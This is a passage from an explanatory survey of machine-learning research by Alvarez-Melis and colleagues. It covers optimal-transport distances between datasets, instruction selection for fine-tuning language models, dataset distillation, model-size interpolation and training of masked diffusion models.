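Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested whether pretraining helped more when the distance between datasets was smaller. In most experiments, they measured the benefit as the relative drop in test error compared with training on the target data alone. They also cropped, rotated or recolored source images to see whether they could use the distance to identify useful changes. For text, they first used the language model BERT to turn sentences into vectors. A negative correlation between distance and benefit means that closer datasets transferred better.

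| Experiment | Correlation between distance and transfer |
|---|---|
| Pairs of datasets of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing | −0.59 |
| Altered versions of MNIST, transferred to USPS (digits from mail) | −0.85 |
| Altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet photographs, transferred to CIFAR-10 | −0.74 |
| Pairs of text datasets | −0.59 |

Under this distance, the dataset closest to MNIST's digits was EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, rather than USPS, another set of digits. Pretraining on EMNIST helped most with MNIST, as the distance predicted. Cropping MNIST images brought them closer to USPS and improved transfer, while most rotations did the opposite.

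Still, a linear correlation of −0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The distance is also the same in both directions, although pretraining on A may help with B more than pretraining on B helps with A. The distance is therefore good for shortlisting datasets but cannot replace testing them.

The exact calculation is slow because comparing labels requires solving many smaller transport problems. For two datasets of n examples each, its worst-case time grows as n⁵ log n. Replacing each label's examples with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives a direct formula for those comparisons, and the time then grows as n²d + d³, where d is the number of input features. If d is fixed and n is large, doubling n makes the worst-case time at least 32 times longer for the exact version, but only about four times longer for the Gaussian version.

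The Gaussian version never exceeds the exact distance and equals it when the label distributions are Gaussian. In a test on MNIST samples, the two were very close, though the exact version was faster for samples below about 5,000 images. The authors warned that the approximation may be unreliable for some datasets and advised users to check it. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs less computation because it uses one-dimensional projections, where transport requires little more than sorting.

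### Moving one dataset toward another

Once there is a number for how far apart two datasets are, an algorithm can try to reduce it. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space*, did this by treating each example as a particle. At each step, the algorithm works out which small change to the example would reduce an objective F fastest, and makes that change:

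x ← x − γ∇F(x)

Here γ is the step size. If F is the squared distance from a single point x to a target at 4, its slope at x = 0 is −8. With a step size of 0.1, the point moves to 0.8 and then to 1.44. In the full method, F is the dataset distance, so the target for each example depends on the coupling and on all the other examples.

Labels complicate this because they can't change gradually. The simplest version moves the inputs, keeps each example's label, and recalculates the Gaussian for each class. A more flexible version gives every example its own label distribution, moves these distributions along with the inputs, and then groups similar distributions into new classes, so the number of classes can change. The objective can also include other goals, such as keeping classes apart.

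The purpose was to adapt the data to the model rather than the reverse, which is useful when the model is too large to retrain or available only through queries. To test this, the researchers moved other datasets toward MNIST, then classified them with an unmodified classifier trained on MNIST. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Before moving | Moved using true labels | Moved without labels |
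|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (digits) | 77.1 | 99.1 | 66.4 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 5.05 | 99.2 | 59.2 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 8.22 | 99.1 | 54.9 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 3.62 | 36.7 | 20.7 |

The figures near 99% overstate the performance to expect in practice, because the algorithm used each image's correct label to decide where to move it and the classifier had only to recognize the result. The authors called this case an upper bound. The last column is more informative because the algorithm instead grouped similar images and treated the groups as labels, though a person or another procedure still had to match the groups to the real classes. In that column, accuracy rose greatly for three datasets but fell for USPS, which the classifier already handled fairly well.

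In a more practical test, the researchers had 100 labeled examples per class from the target dataset and moved 2,000 examples from another dataset toward it. Adding the moved examples to the training data usually improved accuracy, generally by more than ordinary fine-tuning did with the same number of labeled examples. The researchers described the work as a step toward a "data-centric paradigm", and Alvarez-Melis later named his Harvard group after this approach.

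### Revisions for decisions and symmetries

The 2020 distance was deliberately defined without regard to how a model's predictions would be used. In *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024), which appeared at the UAI conference in 2025, Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues, including Alvarez-Melis, argued that this omission can make the distance uninformative. In a predict-then-optimize task, a model's predictions are used to make a decision, as when predicted travel times are used to choose a route. Success is measured by regret, the difference in value between the best possible decision and the one made. A small prediction error that changes the choice of route can therefore do more harm than a large one that leaves it unchanged.

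In their example, a model must choose the most useful resource, where usefulness depends on a feature x between −1 and 1. Two source datasets were equally far from the target under the 2020 distance, but the model trained on the first had zero regret on the target, while the model trained on the second had a regret of nearly 4. The most useful resources have x near 1 in the target and the first source, but near −0.63 in the second.

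The new distance, OTD3, adds the quality of decisions to the ground cost:

c = α_X d(x, x′) + α_Y d(y, y′) + α_W |g(z; y) − g(z′; y′)|

Here z is the best decision for label y, g is its value, and the α terms are weights. The last part compares how good two decisions are instead of how similar they look, so two routes with no roads in common can still count as close. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues also proved that, under smoothness assumptions, a model's regret on new data has an upper limit that rises with this distance.

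They tested OTD3 on choosing resources, finding the easiest route across maps from the video game *Warcraft II*, and ordering stock. Including decisions made the distance much better at predicting transfer in the first two tasks. On the *Warcraft* maps, the best weights were 0.75 for inputs, 0.25 for decisions and zero for labels. Decisions added little in the stock task, where they closely followed the labels. The results therefore give a strong reason to replace the older distance only when labels are a poor guide to decisions.

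Another difficulty is that the researchers found the best weights by checking which predicted transfer most accurately, information that someone choosing a dataset would not yet have. Fixed weights still beat the older distance when there were at least 30 target examples, but choosing weights without transfer results remains an open problem. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026), by other researchers, takes up the general idea and develops another distance based on decisions, with limits on its estimation error that do not depend on the data's dimension.

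In *Bispectral OT* (2025), Alvarez-Melis returned to the problem of rotation with Ma, Hou and colleagues. In word translation, one rotation applied to the whole space, but here each image may be rotated differently. Ordinary transport may match two images because they tilt the same way, even if they show different things.

Their method describes each image in a way that does not change when it rotates. It divides the image into rings around its center and reads each ring as a sequence of values, so that rotating the image only shifts the sequences. A Fourier transform then splits each sequence into waves, with coefficients f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. A shift multiplies fₖ by e^(−ikθ), where θ depends on the size of the shift. The bispectrum combines the coefficients in threes:

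Bᵢⱼ = fᵢ fⱼ f*ᵢ₊ⱼ

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the angle. The shift therefore adds angles of −iθ, −jθ and +(i + j)θ, which cancel out. The bispectrum keeps the relative positions of the waves, so it preserves more of the shape than simpler descriptions that ignore rotation, which discard all information about how the waves line up.

Ma and colleagues matched randomly rotated images to upright ones and counted how often the match was in the same class. On MNIST, the share rose from 33% with ordinary transport to 84% with the bispectrum. On FashionMNIST, it rose from 30% to 76%. But when none of the MNIST images were rotated, ordinary transport did better, with 97% against 86%. Orientation can help distinguish images, since a 6 and a 9 look much more alike without it. The method is best suited to data whose orientation is known to be irrelevant. Extending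 it to three-dimensional rotations still takes too much computation for transport problems, which require comparing every pair of examples.

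## What the Harvard group studies now

The Data-Centric Machine Learning Group studies how data shape the behavior and reliability of AI systems. Alvarez-Melis argues that data are often the scarcest resource in machine learning and the easiest to change, yet researchers lack a systematic understanding of how to use them well. The group has four programs. One uses geometry and optimal transport to study what makes data valuable for learning, and another examines how the structure of data affects training. A third develops ways to reduce, improve and synthesize datasets. The fourth adapts and combines models to suit different constraints and goals.

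### Choosing examples for a language model

Developers often fine-tune a language model for a particular task on pairs of instructions and responses. Large collections of such pairs exist, but many of the pairs have little to do with any one task. Targeted instruction selection means choosing the subset that best trains the model for the task, using a handful of examples from the task (the query set) as a guide. Nobody can try every subset, so researchers look for pairs that resemble the queries.

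In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (ICML, 2026), Nihal Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues examined which parts of these methods matter. Earlier studies had differed in several ways at once, so when one method beat another, it was hard to tell why. For example, one study chose 13,533 pairs using gradients, while another chose 10,000 from a different collection using a model's internal activations. Many studies also left out the model's score before fine-tuning.

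The researchers split each method into two parts, a data representation and a selection algorithm, so that they could change one and hold the other fixed. The representation turns each pair into a list of numbers. They compared three:

- EMBED runs the pair through a small, ready-made sentence encoder.
- RDS+ averages the language model's own internal activations, giving later words more weight.
- LESS uses gradients, which show how training on the pair would change the model's weights. Two pairs count as similar if they would push the weights in similar directions, even if they have no words in common.

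To compute LESS, the researchers first trained the model briefly on 10,000 random pairs and saved four checkpoints. At each checkpoint t, they found the gradient gₜ(q) for every query q and the weight update uₜ(z) that every candidate z would cause. They compressed both to 8,192 numbers and compared their directions:

similarity(q, z) = Σₜ wₜ cos(gₜ(q), uₜ(z))

The weights wₜ reflect the learning rate at each stage of training.

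The selection algorithm then uses the similarities to pick the subset. Suppose there are two queries and room for two examples. Candidates A and B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the first query, candidate C has a similarity of 0.5 to the second, and all the other similarities are near zero. A "doubly greedy" algorithm ranks candidates by their best match to any query, so it picks A and B, neither of which is similar to the second query. A greedy round-robin algorithm takes the best remaining candidate for each query in turn, so it picks A and C. The group also tested two nearest-neighbor methods based on optimal transport and a new method of its own, UOT. UOT solves a version of the transport problem that doesn't require moving all the mass, so it can ignore outliers.

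In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs. The candidate pool held about 198,000 pairs from the Tulu V2 collection. For comparison, the researchers also trained on random subsets of the same sizes. The last column of the table shows which representation led to the best task scores with round-robin selection.

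| Target task | What it tests | Queries | Best representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 81 | LESS |
| Codex | Writing code | 16 | No clear winner |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 8 | RDS+ |
| TyDiQA | Questions in several languages | 9 | LESS |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 70 | LESS |

Another experiment tested whether distance predicts how well a model trained on the data performs, much as Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had done for whole datasets in 2020. The researchers sorted the pool into ten groups, from nearest to the queries to farthest, and trained a model on 500 pairs from each. LESS was the only representation for which the model's loss on the queries rose consistently with distance. With RDS+ and EMBED the relationship was weak, and in some cases the farthest group gave the lowest loss.

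However, lower loss did not always bring better task scores. When the researchers trained on the nearest group, EMBED beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss on the queries. This mismatch matters because users care about a model's answers, and loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the reference responses.

Round-robin selection with LESS tended to work best for small subsets, while UOT and one of the nearest-neighbor methods did better for large ones. As subsets grew, random selection often matched or beat popular methods. The doubly greedy algorithm did poorly on three of the five tasks, perhaps because it chose examples for only some of the queries.

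Nayak and colleagues offered a theoretical account of these patterns. They proved an upper limit on a model's loss on the target task:

task loss ≤ W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) + training loss + λ + sampling error

W is the Wasserstein distance, S the selected subset, Q the queries and T the test examples. λ is large when no single model trained on pairs from the pool does well on all three sets. A better selection algorithm can reduce W(S, Q), but it cannot help if the queries represent the task poorly or the pool lacks examples of the necessary skills.

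A second theorem limits how much the closest possible subset can outperform a random one. Part of that limit shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the subset size and d is the number of dimensions. With all 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 pairs to 10,000 reduces this part by less than 0.04%. If the data varied in only ten dimensions, the reduction would be about 26%. The authors note that the effective dimension may be much lower than 8,192, but the theorem does not predict when random selection will catch up. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and large language models do not satisfy that assumption.

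The results changed with a second candidate pool, 200,000 pairs from the newer Dolci Instruct collection. LESS still tracked the loss on the queries, but RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat its task scores on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS kept its lead on TyDiQA. No selection algorithm was consistently best, and random subsets were again competitive at larger sizes. The advice about which algorithm suits which size may therefore apply only to Tulu V2.

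LESS also takes a lot of compute because it requires gradients for the whole pool. A much smaller model can sometimes choose the data instead. Two models with 135 million parameters chose subsets for Llama 2 that matched or beat random ones on every task, but a third small model's subsets often did no better than random ones. Fine-tuning itself can also lower scores, as it did for the newer Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro. These results are a reason to test the original model and a random subset before using these methods.

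### How data determine the rule a model learns

The examples in a training set can also determine which of two rules a model learns. Tian Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), using small Transformers that turned statements into questions. The group used this task again in its 2025 interpretation study.

To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. Both rules give "Does my unicorn move?" The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main one gives a correct question. The training data included only questions where both rules give the same result.

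The researchers kept these questions the same and varied a side task in which the model copied statements. Some statements had a center-embedded clause, which comes between a subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above. Others had clauses only at the end. For each dataset, they trained 50 models that differed only in their random seeds. None of the 50 learned the correct rule when the copied statements had no center-embedded clauses, but the models strongly favored it when every statement had one. Every model scored 100% on familiar kinds of questions, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

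Mixing the two kinds of statements made training unstable. In some runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions swung widely while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The runs that stabilized ended with either 100% or 0% accuracy on the unfamiliar questions, depending on which rule the model had learned. With some mixtures, the random seed alone determined which rule it learned.

Variety had a similar effect. When the center-embedded statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the models memorized those structures and could not handle new ones. With about five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more the models reliably learned the general rule. The experiments used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 items, and Qin and colleagues warned that the findings may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks.

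### Replacing a dataset with a smaller one

The goal of dataset distillation is to compress a training set into a much smaller synthetic one that trains a model nearly as well. By 2024, researchers had developed elaborate ways to generate the synthetic images. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) asked whether those images were responsible for the results.

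They noticed that nearly all the leading methods also used soft labels. If the ordinary label for a picture is "German shepherd", a soft label might be 70% German shepherd, 20% wolf and the rest other animals. For a simple comparison, they picked real training images at random and gave them soft labels from an already trained classifier, the expert.

The table shows the percentage of test images a new model classified correctly after training on small versions of ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Of the leading methods tested, only SRe²L could handle this dataset at full resolution.

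| Images per class | Random images, ordinary labels | Random images, soft labels | SRe²L: synthetic images, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 20.4 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| 200 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 57.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. SRe²L also stores 300 soft labels for each image, one for each of 300 altered versions. When the researchers labeled random real images the same way, they reached 25.8% accuracy with ten images per class, against 21.3% for the synthetic images. The synthetic images did better only with one image per class, at 2.9% against 1.6%.

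The case against synthetic images is strong for ImageNet but much weaker for smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with one image per class, the best distillation method scored 53.2% and random images with soft labels scored 21.1%. With 50 images per class, the scores were 75.3% and 62.1%.

Qin and colleagues found that soft labels help because they contain information about how classes resemble each other, so even a wrong guess can help a new model learn, for example, which animals look alike. The best labels for very small datasets came from expert models that had not finished training. In one example, the expert that worked best with one image per class gave bison the highest probability, just 2%, for an image of a German shepherd. The expert that worked best with ten images per class identified the dog correctly.

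*Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024), by other researchers, also focuses on labels. It keeps the synthetic images but adds soft labels for parts of each one.

### Making one model into many sizes

Developers usually train each size of a language model separately, which is expensive and leaves large gaps between sizes. In *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a way to produce models of the sizes in between after training only one small model.

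The method has three steps:

1. Divide the layers of a large model, the teacher, into consecutive blocks. Copy the first layer of each block to form a smaller model, the student.
2. Train the student to predict text, to match the teacher's predictions, and to make the output of each of its layers resemble the output of the corresponding block.
3. Replace individual student layers with the original teacher blocks until the model reaches the desired size. This step needs no further training.

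Suppose the teacher has eight layers in four blocks of two, and the student has four layers, one for each block. Replacing one student layer with its teacher block gives a five-layer model, and replacing two or three gives models with six or seven layers. This works because each student layer has learned to do roughly what its whole block does.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student had 2.7 billion parameters. As the researchers put teacher blocks back into the student, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's, though less smoothly for generating answers than for choosing among given ones. Simply removing layers from the teacher made performance drop sharply. Adding teacher blocks to a student that started from random weights brought almost no improvement.

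The patched models performed about as well as models of the same size trained separately, and the larger patched models did better. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspected that the extra training had damaged the separate models because it used the Pile, a public text collection that is probably worse than Qwen's original data. A test with Pythia, a model family originally trained on the Pile, supports this explanation, because the separately trained models did better in that test.

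The method also worked on DistilBERT, an existing compressed version of BERT, but does not work with every compressed model, because many have narrower layers that do not fit the teacher's blocks. Developers also need to keep the teacher's weights in memory, both to train the student and to build the other sizes.

### Memory, search and the order of words

Alvarez-Melis has also studied reasoning and model design with colleagues at Harvard and the Kempner Institute. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) examines mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, or experts, but send each word or word fragment to only a few of them. Adding experts gives a model more parameters with little extra computation.

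The researchers showed mathematically that this helps much more with memorization than with some kinds of reasoning. To memorize n random examples of width m, a mixture needs roughly √(nm) active parameters, while an ordinary, "dense" model needs roughly n. For a million examples of width 100, that is about 10,000 parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But a one-layer mixture that is too narrow can't determine whether two points in a large network are connected through a third, however many experts it has, while a somewhat wider dense model can.

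Experiments supported this. On factual questions, mixtures matched dense models with the same total number of parameters while using far less computation. They did worse than those dense models on common sense and mathematics, so their total parameter count can make them seem better at reasoning than they are. Their lower computation can still make them a good choice.

Qin also led a 2025 study with Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, on whether a model should explore and correct its mistakes in one long answer or make many separate attempts. The team trained small models on Sudoku and on CountDown, a game in which players combine four numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4. Some models learned from records of a search program's work, including its dead ends. Others learned only from correct solutions and made several attempts at each test puzzle.

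With equal computation, models that backtracked did better on Sudoku than models that made separate attempts, but worse on CountDown. The search program they were trained to imitate solved only 57% of the CountDown training puzzles, and they learned its inefficient search methods. Making these models larger did not help, but shortening the records by leaving out one step of the search brought them about level with the models that made separate attempts. The program solved nearly every Sudoku puzzle, so its records were a better guide. Backtracking was also more useful when a solution took many steps, as in Sudoku.

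Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of imitation, raised the backtracking model's accuracy on CountDown to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further ones helped little. These comparisons depend on answers being easy to check, and Qin and colleagues left harder-to-check tasks for later work.

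The latest of these projects, *Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), is about training masked diffusion models on the situations they will actually meet. These models start with a fully hidden text and fill in the words in any order, often several at a time. Jaeyeon Kim and Jonathan Geuter contributed equally to the paper.

Developers normally train these models by hiding random words. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible patterns of hidden and visible words, and each additional word doubles the number. But in use, a model typically fills in the words it is most confident about first, so only a small share of those patterns come up.

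The new method, PUMA, starts with a fully hidden training sentence and finds the positions where the current model is most confident. It reveals the correct words there, trains on the resulting partly hidden sentence, and repeats. The researchers proved that PUMA does not change which predictions are optimal, because its choice of positions depends only on the words already visible.

In tests on math problems with a model of 125 million parameters, PUMA reached the same accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer training steps. Each step took about 11% longer in the researchers' implementation, so training was closer to 2.1 times faster in actual time. When the model started from the weights of an ordinary language model, PUMA needed about a quarter of the steps. It also raised the score of a coding model with seven billion parameters by about ten percentage points on one benchmark, while standard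 fine-tuning raised it by at most three. PUMA has to process each example several times, so it is hard to use efficiently when developers want to go through their data only once. Kim and colleagues have not tested it for training larger models from scratch.
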